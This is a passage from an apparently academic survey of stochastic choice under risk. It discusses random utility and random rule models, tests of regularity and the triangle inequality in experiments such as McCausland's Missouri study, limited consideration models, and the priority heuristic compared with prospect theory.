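With more than two options, a natural version of the regret rule measures the forgone gain on each side of the coin against the best option available. Between the sure amount and the heads bet, the rule picks the heads bet, because its largest forgone gain is 4 dollars and the sure amount's is 5. When the tails bet is added, the largest forgone gain becomes 6 dollars for the sure amount, 10 for the heads bet, and 9 for the tails bet. The rule now picks the sure amount, so adding an option has made an existing one more attractive, which violates regularity.

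In pairs, the rule picks the tails bet over both alternatives and the heads bet over the sure amount. Those choices fit a ranking with the sure amount last, so an experiment that offered only pairs would not reveal the violation. If a person uses the rule with probability w and otherwise picks at random from the menu, the violation appears once w exceeds 1/7. At w = 0.2, adding the tails bet to a menu of the heads bet and the sure amount raises the sure amount's share from 40% to 47%.

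Berbeglia (2018), in *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model*, defines a class of models that departs from maximisation in a simpler way. Each type of chooser has a ranking of the options and a number i, and takes the option ranked i-th among those on offer. Types with i = 1 maximise, so the class contains every random utility model. A type with i = 2 always takes the second-ranked option, as a diner might order the second-cheapest wine.

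Berbeglia applies the model to an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which people chose among Minolta cameras. One group chose between cameras priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and split evenly. A second group could also choose a camera at $469.99, and 22% took the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's share rose when a third option was added, so no random utility model fits. Berbeglia's model reproduces the figures exactly with four types.

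| Ranking, best first | Position chosen | Share | From two cameras | From three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, expensive, middle | First | 22% | Cheap | Cheap |
| Middle, expensive, cheap | First | 29% | Middle | Middle |
| Expensive, middle, cheap | First | 21% | Middle | Expensive |
| Expensive, middle, cheap | Second | 28% | Cheap | Middle |

The middle camera loses the third type's 21% and gains the fourth type's 28%. The fit is weak evidence by itself, because four types can easily match so few numbers and other explanations would fit them as well. For example, people may have taken the expensive camera's price as a sign of what a good camera costs.

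When people must choose one of two lotteries, Berbeglia's model reduces to random utility and so obeys the triangle inequality. Its extra types add nothing here, because choosing the second-ranked of two options is the same as choosing the first under the reversed ranking. The two models' predictions differ only for menus of three or more lotteries.

### Weights that change with the menu

Rules that are ordinary rankings can also break the triangle inequality if people use them in different proportions on different menus. Suppose someone uses only the worst-outcome and best-outcome rules, and looks at the best outcome mainly when it is likely. L2 pays its top prize with probability 0.6, so they use the best-outcome rule 80% of the time when choosing between L1 and L2. L3 pays its top prize with probability 0.1, so they use the worst-outcome rule 80% of the time when choosing between L1 and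 L3. Both rules rank L3 above L2. They therefore choose L2 over L1 with probability 0.8, L1 over L3 with probability 0.8 and L3 over L2 with probability 1, which sum to 2.6 and exceed the inequality's limit of 2.

Manzini and Mariotti study this case in general, with two rankings and weights that vary freely from menu to menu. They argue that such variation is natural, since a tempting dish may make a person more impulsive and time pressure may matter more when the menu is long. The model allows for the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than a target raises the target's share. This happens if the added option shifts weight towards the ranking that puts the target first.

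Manzini and Mariotti show that this model has testable content even with free weights. The conditions depend only on whether the probability of choosing an option is zero, one or in between. If a person sometimes chooses an option from a menu, they must still sometimes choose it when other options are removed, and if they always choose it, they must still always choose it. If a new option is added and is ever chosen, it must make some certain choice uncertain or some possible choice impossible. If it has such an effect on an option in one menu, it must have such an effect on that option in every smaller menu that contains it.

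For the person who mixes worst and best outcomes, these conditions mean that L2 is never chosen from the full menu and never beats L3, regardless of the gate. One careless click could refute either prediction. Adding the attention rules keeps careless clicks from refuting the model, but it also makes every choice between two lotteries possible, so the model loses its predictions about pairs.

Random rule models also vary the weights in a second way, by rescaling them over the active rules. This rescaling need not take the model outside random utility. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a person who first draws an attribute that at least one option has, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks an option with that attribute. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, the person chooses a bus over a train 60%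 of the time. With three buses and a train on the menu, each bus is chosen 20% of the time and the train 40%. If the menu has no train, the train attribute drops out and the model rescales the remaining weights, much as a random rule model does over active rules. Gul and colleagues prove that every model of this form is a random utility model.

A similar argument covers pairs of lotteries when each rule scores each lottery separately, gives no recommendation only when the two lotteries tie, and has the same unscaled weight on every menu. Drawing rules until one gives a recommendation is equivalent to putting the rules in a random order, with heavier rules more likely to come early, and using the first rule that gives a recommendation. Each order ranks the lotteries, with later rules settling the ties left by earlier ones. The probability of each order does not depend on the menu, so the result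 is a random utility model.

The argument fails when a rule is inactive for reasons other than a tie in scores. Suppose a person chooses between pairs of three lotteries, which pay $10 with probability 60%, $11 with probability 50% and $12 with probability 40%. One rule picks the better chance of winning, but only if the chances differ by more than 15 percentage points, in the spirit of Rubinstein's similarity judgements. The other picks the larger prize. Only the prize rule is active when the person compares $10 with $11 or $11 with $12, so they always choose the larger prize. Both rules are active when they compare $10 with $12, and they choose $10 whenever they draw the chance rule. The probabilities of choosing $11 over $10, $12 over $11 and $10 over $12 therefore sum to 2 plus the chance rule's weight. The triangle inequality limits this sum to 2, so any positive weight violates it.

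Larger menus create the same problem even for rules based on scores. Suppose a rule with a weight of 0.8 scores b and c equally, both above a, and another with a weight of 0.2 ranks a above both. From a and b, the person picks a 20% of the time. When c is added, b and c tie under the first rule, which becomes inactive, so the person always picks a.

### The price of flexibility

These departures let random rule models explain behaviour that random utility rules out, but the models may then rule out nothing. With both attention rules and unrestricted weights, a researcher can match any frequencies from pairs of lotteries, as the discussion of the gate showed. Seror's *Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk* therefore tests whether a few rules explain more of a person's choices than they would if the same number of left choices fell on random menus. It does not treat the existence of some rule-based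 explanation as evidence.

Even with fixed weights, a random rule model can fit any choice frequencies if its library of rules is large enough. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2021), in *Progressive Random Choice*, consider mixtures of choice functions, where a choice function is any complete list of what a person would choose from each menu, whether or not those choices are consistent. They note that every possible pattern of choice probabilities comes from some mixture of this kind, with one set of weights for all menus. Three options allow 24 choice functions, of which 6 follow a ranking, and four options allow 20,736, of which 24 follow a ranking.

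The empirical content of a random rule model therefore comes from limits on the rules in its library and the features its gate uses. A short library excludes most choice functions, and a gate that uses only certain features gives the same weights to menus that share those features. If every rule also makes the same recommendation on two such menus, the model predicts the same frequency for both. Each time a researcher responds to a failed prediction by adding a rule or a feature, the model loses some of that content.

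Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu instead restrict the types to ones that can be ordered along one dimension, such as boldness. From any menu, a bolder type never chooses a less bold option than a more cautious type does. This restriction excludes no choice frequencies, but it makes the mixture of types unique. To find the mixture, a researcher sorts the options in each menu from least to most bold and divides the occasions among them in that order.

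With L1 as the least bold lottery and L3 as the boldest, the method gives three types with equal shares for the frequencies from the mixture of worst, best and modal outcomes.

| Type | L1 or L2 | L1 or L3 | L2 or L3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | L1 | L1 | L2 | L1 |
| Middle | L2 | L1 | L3 | L2 |
| Bold | L2 | L3 | L3 | L3 |

The cautious and bold types each choose according to a ranking, but the middle type chooses in a cycle. Earlier, three consistent rules produced the same frequencies. The method gives a unique result only if the types line up in the assumed order. In some cases the data can also reveal the order, for example when every type follows it more closely on smaller menus.

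### Consistent frequencies from inconsistent choosers

Random utility can fit well when one type is cyclical, and also when nobody in the population has a ranking. *Irrational Random Utility Models* illustrates this with two populations of restaurant diners. In the first, half prefer chicken to steak, half prefer steak to chicken, and everyone puts frogs' legs last. The second has two equally common types whose choices depend on the menu. One type chooses chicken over steak, but switches to steak if frogs' legs are also available. The other does the opposite. Each dish has the same share on every menu in both populations, though neither type in the second maximises any preference.

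The substitution works because the inconsistencies cancel, but in this example a small change in the shares is enough to break it. If 51% of the original diners prefer chicken and 49% prefer steak, at least 2% of any population that produces the same shares must have the chicken ranking. The paper derives the exact condition, which it calls the correlation bounds. Each ranking has a sum, which is the total of the shares choosing that ranking's top option in each menu, leaving out the pair of its two worst options. If there are K menus of two or more options in total, an explanation without any consistent choosers exists if and only if none of these sums exceeds K − 2.

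With three lotteries, K is 4 and the limit is 2. In the worst, best and modal example, the sum is 4/3 for every ranking, well below the limit. In one explanation without rankings, a person follows the cycle "L2 over L1, L1 over L3, L3 over L2" on two-thirds of occasions and the opposite cycle on the rest, and chooses at random from the full menu. More generally, the paper proves that whenever a random utility model gives no ranking a probability above one-quarter, its choice frequencies can also be explained without rankings, so those frequencies cannot be used to distinguish widely spread preferences from well-balanced inconsistencies.

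Because the two models can predict the same frequencies, a researcher can conclude less from a good fit to random utility, whether the data come from a group or from one person over many occasions, but a bad fit still rules out random utility.

In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) consider a researcher who knows only which options each type might choose, and wants to learn how common each type is. They prove that the choice frequencies from a single menu reveal this, except in rare coincidences, exactly when the researcher can match every type with a different option that it might choose. Two lotteries can therefore reveal the shares of at most two types, so Seror has to combine many pairs to estimate the weights of twelve rules.

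The full menu of L1, L2 and L3 gives more information about the rule weights. The worst-outcome rule picks L1, the modal-outcome rule picks L2 and the best-outcome rule picks L3, so if a person uses only these rules, each lottery's choice frequency equals the weight of the rule that picks it. With a fourth rule in the library, three lotteries are again too few to determine the weights.

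## Tests of random utility across menus of different sizes

If a person's choice probabilities violate even one Block–Marschak inequality, no random utility model can explain them, whatever utility function or form of noise it assumes. Most experiments on risky choice offer only pairs of lotteries, which test only part of the theory. For decades the debate was about whether people choose in cycles. A few recent experiments offer every menu that can be formed from a set of options.

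### Cycles in choices between pairs

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tried to get people to make cyclical choices. He used five lotteries, each offering a single prize or nothing.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize in dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 7/24 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| T2 | 8/24 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| T3 | 9/24 | 4.50 | 1.69 |
| T4 | 10/24 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
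| T5 | 11/24 | 4.00 | 1.83 |

Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a circle, which made those of neighbouring lotteries hard to tell apart. Tversky expected people to take the larger prize when the chances looked alike and to go by expected value when they clearly differed, much as in Rubinstein's later similarity procedure. If only neighbours look alike, this rule picks T1 over T2, T2 over T3 and T3 over T1. Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern. Each chose 20 times from every pair, and several of them chose in cycles.

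That result is weaker evidence against random utility than it looks. Tversky tested whether majority choices were transitive, but random utility allows majority choices to form a cycle if the majorities are not too large. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of Tversky's criterion for only one of the eight students.

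Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that researchers should test the triangle inequality instead. For pairs drawn from five lotteries, it captures everything that random utility implies. They collected 20 choices per pair from each of 18 people and reexamined older studies, including Tversky's. Much of the data from experiments designed to produce intransitive choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings. Even majority cycles were rare in the new data. McCausland and colleagues report that a later reanalysis found evidence of them worth mentioning for only two of the 18 people.

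Michael Birnbaum objected that choice frequencies discard too much information. Suppose someone follows Tversky's cycle for the first ten repetitions and the opposite cycle for the last ten. They choose each lottery half the time in every pair in the cycle, so their choices satisfy the triangle inequality even though their preferences were never transitive. The switch is visible in the order of their answers but not in the frequencies. Birnbaum also argued that the statistical test wrongly assumed the 18 people's answers were independent from one repetition to the next. Regenwetter and several co-authors replied that Birnbaum's own tests of independence had unknown error rates, but his point about opposite cycles still holds.

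### Every menu of five lotteries

McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues wanted to test random utility itself, "no more and no less". This requires choices from all 26 menus of two or more options. They recruited 141 people at the University of Missouri and used Tversky's lotteries, with the prizes updated to 2014 dollars. Each person chose six times from every menu, making 156 choices. The experimenters mixed these in random order with 40 choices among other lotteries, which made the repetitions harder to recognise. Each participant received 10 dollars and had one of their choices played out for real money.

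Most participants paid attention. Among the 40 extra questions, 11 included a lottery with both the largest prize and the best chance of winning, and 11 included one with the smallest prize and the worst chance. A hundred participants always chose the obviously best lottery and never the obviously worst. Another 25 made one mistake.

McCausland and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data. Here one model allows any choice probabilities at all, and the other is the same model cut down to the probabilities that satisfy the inequalities. In this case the factor has a simple form:

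Bayes factor = (probability that the inequalities hold, given the data) / (probability that they hold before seeing the data),

where the unrestricted model supplies both probabilities. Before any data, that model gave random utility a probability of only about 6%, because the inequalities exclude most patterns of choice. If a person's choices raise the figure to 18%, the Bayes factor is 3, and someone who started with even odds between the two models should now favour random utility by three to one.

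The factor limits how strong the evidence can be in one direction but not in the other. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the factor cannot rise above 1/0.06, or about 17, however much data is collected, but it can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

| Evidence about random utility | Bayes factor | People |
|---|---|---|
| Modestly in favour | 2.7 to 3.5 | 22 |
| Barely in favour | 1 to 2.7 | 93 |
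| Barely against | 0.37 to 1 | 17 |
| Moderately against | 0.05 to 0.37 | 5 |
| Strongly against | below 0.02 | 4 |

The evidence favours random utility for 115 of the 141 people, but only weakly. Even for the person with the strongest evidence in its favour, the probability that every inequality held rose only from 6% to about 21%.

Together, the small pieces of evidence make a strong case for random utility. McCausland and colleagues considered a model in which each person satisfies random utility with some probability and is otherwise unrestricted. With that probability set at 0.9, the model outperforms, by a factor of about 10^25, a model in which nobody is restricted. Values from 0.8 to 0.96 do nearly as well, and values outside that range do considerably worse. A large majority of people therefore seem to satisfy random utility, though a few clearly do not.

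It is less certain how much of this support is for the inequalities themselves. The unrestricted model has a parameter for how closely a person's choices from one menu resemble their choices from another. The data favour a strong resemblance, and the stronger the resemblance the researcher assumes at the start, the smaller the advantage of random utility. The direction of the evidence rarely changed across the nine versions of the model that McCausland and colleagues tried, but they acknowledge that strong resemblance is hard to distinguish from random utility. Someone whose choices are similar across menus but slightly violate the inequalities would look much like someone who satisfies them.

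The experiment also provides little evidence about the more complicated inequalities, so in practice it was a test of regularity. About 73% of the choice patterns that satisfy regularity also satisfy random utility, and this figure was about the same before and after taking the data into account.

### What six repetitions can detect

A test of the triangle inequality can have low statistical power when each pair is repeated only six times. Suppose someone follows Tversky's cyclic rule on 60% of occasions and otherwise tosses a coin. In each pair from T1, T2 and T3 they choose in the direction of the cycle 80% of the time, so the three probabilities add up to 2.4, above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. A person exactly at the limit would make 16 or more of the 18 choices in the direction of the cycle at most about 3% of the time, so a test with a 5% error rate can reject random utility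 only at 16 or more. The person with the cyclic rule makes that many choices in the direction of the cycle only 27% of the time.

With 20 repetitions, as in Regenwetter's experiment, the chance of detecting that person rises to about 70%. Six repetitions would have a 73% chance of detecting someone who uses the rule on 80% of occasions. These figures are for a single set of three lotteries. The Missouri design has more power, because Tversky's rule produces cycles in several sets of three and larger menus add information. Still, a person who breaks the inequalities by a modest amount could easily be among the 93 whose evidence barely favours random utility.

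Repeating the questions more often can change how people choose, because they learn, tire or start to recognise the questions. McCausland and colleagues checked for this drift by counting how often each person switched between the two lotteries in a pair. Twelve of the 141 participants switched less often than independent choices would predict, at the 5% level, compared with about seven expected by chance. In all ten pairs, one participant chose one lottery for a while, then switched to the other and never went back.

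Drift of this kind does not necessarily make someone fail the test. If a person follows one mixture of rankings early on and another later, their overall choice frequencies still fit a mixture of rankings, provided the menus are spread evenly over the session. Drift can also help someone pass, as in Birnbaum's example of two opposite cycles.

### What a pass means for rules

The Missouri results count against random rule models in which many people rely heavily on Tversky's rule or any other rule that produces cycles. If many people did, far more than nine of the 141 should have shown at least moderate evidence against random utility. The results also count against models in which many people rely heavily on rules that make an option more attractive when another is added, at least with lotteries like these.

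Choices that satisfy random utility are not evidence against rules that rank the lotteries, such as "take the largest prize" and "take the best chance of winning", because a person who mixes such rules in fixed proportions also satisfies random utility.

Seror's library of twelve rules could hardly have failed on these pairs. The worst amount and the most likely amount are zero in all five lotteries, so the rules that compare those amounts do not favor either lottery in a pair. The regret and disappointment rules do not favor either one. The best-outcome rule, the midrange rule and the first salience rule select the lottery with the larger prize, and the second salience rule selects the one with the smaller prize. Since each lottery appeared equally often on the left and on the right of a pair, the attention rules are equivalent to a coin toss. With fixed weights, the library is therefore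 a mixture of one ranking, its reverse and a coin toss, which always satisfies random utility.

Even rules that are rankings can break the triangle inequality when the gate changes their weights with the menu. The Missouri data therefore limit how sharply the weights can change from one menu to the next. Smaller changes are still possible and might be all that a random rule model needs.

For three of the four people who clearly failed, the estimates suggest that they chose fairly consistently whenever the same menu came up. Carelessness would more likely produce erratic choices. Their choices seem to have depended systematically on the menu, as one would expect from people following a rule that depends on the whole menu, but four people are too few to identify the rule.

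The lotteries were also a fairly weak test of regularity. The best-documented violation of regularity is the attraction effect, also called asymmetric dominance, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982. Jörg Rieskamp and colleagues called the effect "highly robust" in a 2006 survey. None of Tversky's five lotteries dominates another, so the effect could not appear in the experiment.

### Pooled choices over 32 kinds of options

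Asking each person about a menu only once is one way to avoid tiring participants. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, surveyed 1,042 Canadian adults about 32 sets of five options, including pizzas, film stars, travel destinations and mobile phone plans. Each of the 26 menus in a set went to about 40 people. Each person saw only one menu from each set, so it is much safer here to assume that answers are independent.

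In most of the 32 sets, the evidence slightly favoured random utility or was close to neutral. As in Missouri, it was weak for any single set and much stronger for all of them together. Regularity usually did a little better than random utility, which is faint evidence that the more complicated inequalities may not hold. The researchers had designed some of the sets to provoke context effects such as asymmetric dominance. With 40 people per menu, though, a rise in an option's share from 50% to 60% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 11 percentage points, so effects of that size could have gone largely undetected.

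A stricter condition, the multiplicative inequality, fared worse. If every option has its own independent error, as with logit noise, an option's share in a menu of three must be at least the product of its shares in the two pairs that contain it. In its general form, this inequality failed decisively in three sets, one of which asked which of several cities was furthest north. The failure is evidence against independent noise as a description of the group, though not necessarily of any member. Suppose half the people always put z last and choose evenly between x and y, and the other half always put x last and choose evenly between y and z. Each half satisfies the inequality, but the group as a whole violates it. The group chooses y three-quarters of the time from either pair that contains it but only half the time from all three, which is less than the product of 9/16.

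Averaging people who all satisfy random utility cannot create a violation of it, but averaging can hide violations. It pulls choice frequencies towards the middle, and the triangle inequality holds automatically when every pair splits somewhere between one-third and two-thirds. McCausland and colleagues therefore put little weight on the triangle inequality's near-perfect record in their pooled data. This is also a reason to trust the Missouri experiment more about individual behaviour, even though it provides little evidence about each person.

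### Limited consideration

A person may also fail to choose the best lottery because they never looked at it. In models of limited consideration, the person first notices a subset of the menu, called the consideration set, and then picks their favourite from it. The rule "always left" is an extreme case in which the person considers only the leftmost lottery.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give the simplest version. The person has one fixed ranking and notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others. The probability of choosing a is then γ(a) multiplied by the probability of noticing none of the better options. If someone prefers L2 to L1 and L1 to L3, and notices each with probability 0.8, they choose L2 80% of the time, L1 16% and L3 3.2%. In the remaining 0.8% of cases they notice nothing and get a default.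 Removing L2 would make L1 and L3 more likely to be chosen, whereas removing L3 would not change the probabilities of choosing L1 or L2.

This person's choices satisfy random utility. They choose as if they had decided which options to notice before seeing the menu. Missing an option has the same effect on their choice as ranking it below the default, so each occasion corresponds to a ranking, and the probabilities of those rankings do not depend on the menu.

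Richard Brady and John Rehbeck's logit attention model (2016) drops the independence. Each subset D of the options has an attention weight η(D), and the probability of considering D from menu A is

η(D) / Σ η(C),

where the sum runs over every subset C of the menu, including the empty one. Suppose four subsets have equal weights and the rest have almost none: the empty set, L1 alone, L2 alone, and L1 together with L3. From a menu of L1 and L2, the person considers nothing, L1 or L2 with equal probability, so L1's share is one-third. Adding L3 brings the fourth subset into play. If the person prefers L1 to L3, L1's share rises to one-half, which breaks regularity.

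Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*, tested these models against random utility in a large online experiment. They conclude that random utility cannot explain the population's choices, and they do not reject logit attention. A working-paper version, *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), describes the design and reports results for each level of difficulty.

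In August and September 2018, 2,135 people in the United States made 12,297 choices. Every menu included a default of 12 tokens for certain and at least one of five lotteries, with prizes from 0 to 50 tokens. Each person saw either all five lotteries at once or two separate menus that divided the five between them, and the group covered all 31 possible menus. The experimenters also varied how hard it was to read the lottery prizes. Each prize was a string of five two-digit numbers to add and subtract at high difficulty, three numbers at medium difficulty, and a single number at low difficulty. The default needed no arithmetic. Each person faced each of their menus at all three levels, from hardest to easiest.

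People took the default more often when the arithmetic was harder. The table gives p-values for each model in the working paper. A small value means that data this far from the model would rarely arise if the model were true. The three columns on the right add the assumption that people maximise expected utility.

| Difficulty | Random utility | Random expected utility | Logit attention | Independent noticing |
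|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 | below 0.002 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.09 | below 0.002 | 0.48 | not reported |
| High | 0.90 | below 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

When the difficulty levels are tested separately, random utility fails only at medium difficulty, and only at the 10% significance level. It is clearly rejected when the three levels are combined. Averaging across levels cannot create a violation, so at least one level must violate random utility. Medium difficulty is the obvious candidate because it was also the only level at which a formal test found a violation of regularity. The working paper describes the 12,297 choices as independent, but each person answered every menu three times, so the combined test may look more precise than it is.

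Aguiar and colleagues also tested whether a single distribution of preferences could explain choices at all three levels. They rejected this for random utility (p < 0.002) but not for logit attention (p = 0.66), so preferences could have stayed the same while attention changed. This is good evidence that the layout of a question affects choices. It is weaker evidence against random utility as a description of repeated choices, since most experiments keep the layout fixed. The order of the levels also complicates the result, because people had already seen the menu twice when they reached the easiest version.

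Logit attention's success should also be discounted somewhat. With five lotteries, the model has 31 free attention weights, one for each default frequency in the data, so it can match those frequencies exactly as long as none of the implied weights is negative. The main test is whether the remaining choices fit a mixture of rankings once the model has accounted for attention. The working paper proves that the model would fit any frequencies if the weights could vary freely from menu to menu. Limited consideration therefore has the same weakness as a random rule model with an unrestricted gate.

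About 24% of people may have missed their best option at high difficulty, 17% at medium and 4% at low, according to the working paper's estimates. If those figures are roughly right, inattention matters much less in an ordinary experiment that simply states the prizes. A random rule model fitted to data from such an experiment should then need little weight on "always left" and "always right", unless those rules account for something else, such as ordinary noise.

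### Repetition, postponed choices and overload

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) studied repeated choice from menus of two, three and four lotteries. Their paper, *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, has since been retitled *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*. The 308 participants, in Britain and Germany, faced each of 15 menus five times. They could postpone a decision, at a cost of 50 pence or cents if that question was drawn for payment.

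Dohmen and Gerasimou found that by the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that fitted a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first round, although nobody had received any feedback. About a quarter behaved as if they had one ranking across all 75 decisions when ties were allowed, since a person who is indifferent between two lotteries can switch between them without changing preferences. These consistent participants overlapped considerably with those who satisfied the main conditions of random utility.

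Some of that overlap is automatic, because a single strict ranking is the simplest random utility model. A single rule could also produce such a ranking, for example always taking the lottery with the best worst outcome and breaking ties in a fixed order. The design also uses only 15 of 120 possible menus, which leaves many of the Block–Marschak sums untested. The study is more useful as evidence about stability. As in the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people became more consistent over the session, so averaged frequencies overstate how much their choices vary by the end.

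Participants seldom postponed a choice, and mostly did so when the menu was hard. The option to postpone reflects a concern about choice overload, in which people choose a default because a menu is too large. If the default's share rose as menus grew, it would violate regularity. Aguiar and colleagues found no statistical support for overload in their experiment, where the default's share generally fell as menus grew.

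Mark Dean, Dilip Ravindran and Jörg Stoye reached a different conclusion in 2022. The usual test for choice overload checks whether people choose the default more often from larger menus, and it can easily miss the effect. New options should normally draw people away from the default, so overload may be present even when the default's share falls, if it falls too little. Their test uses repeated choices and the further inequalities of random utility to calculate how far the share should fall. In their experiment, the options were arithmetic expressions and the default was a plain number. As Dohmen and Gerasimou summarise the result, people were more likely to take the default from larger menus. These participants had to work out sums, as Aguiar's did at the harder levels. The Missouri participants, most of whom satisfied random utility, could instead read each prize and its probability directly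 from a pie chart.

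## Heuristics against utility models in lottery choice, and direct evidence of rule use

Choices that satisfy random utility can still come from simple rules, so researchers have also compared particular rules with fitted utility models. Some have asked people to state their rules or recorded what people look at before choosing.

### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, argued that one rule of thumb predicts what most people choose when a choice is difficult. For two lotteries that each pay one or two amounts, with no losses, it has three steps:

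1. Compare the lowest amounts. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest amount on the menu, take the lottery whose lowest amount is higher.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the lowest amount. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the lottery with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, take the lottery with the higher top amount.

In the first step, the person rounds a tenth of the largest amount to the nearest "prominent number", such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. On the menu of L1 (5 dollars for sure) and L2 (a 60% chance of 12 dollars), a tenth of 12 dollars is 1.20 dollars, which rounds to 1. The lowest amounts differ by 5 dollars, which is more than 1, so the person picks L1 without using L2's probability.

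The heuristic can also produce the common-ratio effect. If both chances of winning fall to a fifth of their original values, the choice is between a 20% chance of 5 dollars and a 12% chance of 12 dollars. Both lotteries now have a lowest amount of zero, and the chances of getting it, 80% and 88%, are less than 10 percentage points apart, so the third step picks the 12-dollar prize. But if the chances fall only to a quarter, the gap is exactly 10 points and the heuristic still picks the 5-dollar prize.

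Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies. They counted a success whenever the heuristic picked the lottery that most participants had chosen. For cumulative prospect theory, they used parameters that other researchers had estimated from different problems. The last column shows how well the theory did when its parameters were estimated from the same problems.

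| Problems | Number | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, borrowed parameters | Prospect theory, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lotteries | 14 | 100% | 64% | not available |
| Lotteries with five amounts | 90 | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Gambles against sure amounts | 56 | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| Randomly generated lotteries | 100 | 85% | 82% | 99% |

Overall, the heuristic predicted 87% of the majority choices, and prospect theory with borrowed parameters predicted 77%. The worst-outcome rule predicted only 49%, largely because the worst outcomes were often equal, so its prediction was often a guess. Borrowing parameters prevents a flexible theory from fitting noise, but it puts prospect theory at a disadvantage if the two groups of participants had different attitudes to risk.

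Predicting majorities is also much easier than predicting individual choices. In one of the simple problems, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. In another, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The heuristic predicts both majorities correctly, but it is wrong about 20% of the individual choices in the first problem and 35% in the second. Because it always predicts the same choice for the same problem, it can't explain on its own why a person chooses differently when the problem is repeated.

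The heuristic also predicts that people will choose faster when they need only the first step than when they need all three. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students in Linz. With two-amount lotteries, the median time was 9.3 seconds when one step was enough and 10.1 seconds when three were needed. With five-amount lotteries, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. This supports the heuristic only modestly, because a large difference between the worst outcomes might make a choice quicker whatever method people use.

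### Evidence against a single heuristic

The heuristic makes some implausible choices when one lottery is much better on average. If L2's prize rises to 70 dollars, a tenth of it rounds to 5, and the heuristic still picks the certain 5 dollars over a 60% chance of 70. Brandstätter and colleagues accept that it fails on such menus. They divided another 450 problems into quarters by the ratio of the expected values. The heuristic beat every rival by at least 16 percentage points in the quarter where expected values were closest. In the quarter where they were furthest apart, it did only slightly better than a coin toss, and choosing the higher expected value worked about as well as the best utility model.

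Brandstätter and colleagues therefore restrict the heuristic to difficult choices, roughly those where neither expected value is more than twice the other. Critics can object that people would then have to calculate expected values before using a rule that is meant to spare them that calculation. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that people might instead glance over the amounts and probabilities and turn to the heuristic only if no single difference stands out.

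Michael Birnbaum found a different problem when he offered people a draw from one of two urns, each holding 100 marbles. In urn A, 85 marbles paid 100 dollars and 15 paid 50. In urn B, 95 paid 100 dollars and 5 paid 7. Only 20% chose B. But 63% chose B when he split A's 50-dollar marbles and B's 100-dollar marbles into two colours each, which left the chance of winning each amount unchanged. The priority heuristic predicts A both times, because A's worst outcome is far better. Cumulative prospect theory can't explain the reversal either, since it uses only the total probability of each amount. A much cruder rule, which adds up the amounts listed for each urn, ignores the probabilities and picks the larger total, predicts both majorities. The totals for A and B are 150 and 107 before the split and 200 and 207 after it. But this rule did no better than guessing on the 260 problems.

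The priority heuristic predicts nine of the ten majority choices among Tversky's five lotteries, including the cycle, for the students he had selected. Someone who always followed it would choose T1 over T3, T3 over T5 and T5 over T1, which would violate the triangle inequality by the largest possible amount. But only nine of the 141 people in the Missouri experiment showed even moderate evidence against random utility, so few of them can have followed the heuristic consistently.

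The heuristic also predicts individual choices poorly. In Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder (2019), *What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?*, it predicted 53.8% of choices, barely better than a coin toss, while cumulative prospect theory, with parameters fitted to each person, predicted 76.9%. The choices came from an experiment by Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur in which 64 people answered 276 lottery problems in two sessions a week apart.

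### Toolboxes of rules

A natural response is that people switch between several rules. Psychologists call the set of rules a toolbox. The danger is that a researcher can always improve the fit by adding another rule, which Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013) call "strategy sprawl" in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*.

In their model, a person draws rule j with a fixed probability β(j), and the probabilities add up to 1. The person also makes a random choice with probability ε, whichever rule they drew. If someone uses the worst-outcome rule 60% of the time and the best-outcome rule 40% of the time, with ε = 0.2, the probability of choosing L1 over L2 is

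0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

This is a random rule model without a gate, in which ε takes the place of the attention rules.

Scheibehenne and colleagues compare toolboxes with Bayes factors to discourage overly large ones. A model's score is the probability it assigns to the observed choices, averaged over all the parameter values it allowed beforehand. A larger toolbox spreads probability over more patterns of choice, so each pattern gets less.

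Suppose rules A and B disagree on ten menus and a person follows A on all ten. If there are no errors, a model that contains only A gives this result a probability of 1. If a toolbox contains both rules and treats every split between them as equally likely beforehand, the probability is 1/11. Adding a third rule that also disagrees with A on every menu lowers it to 1/66. The data therefore favour A alone by 11 to 1 over the first toolbox and by 66 to 1 over the second.

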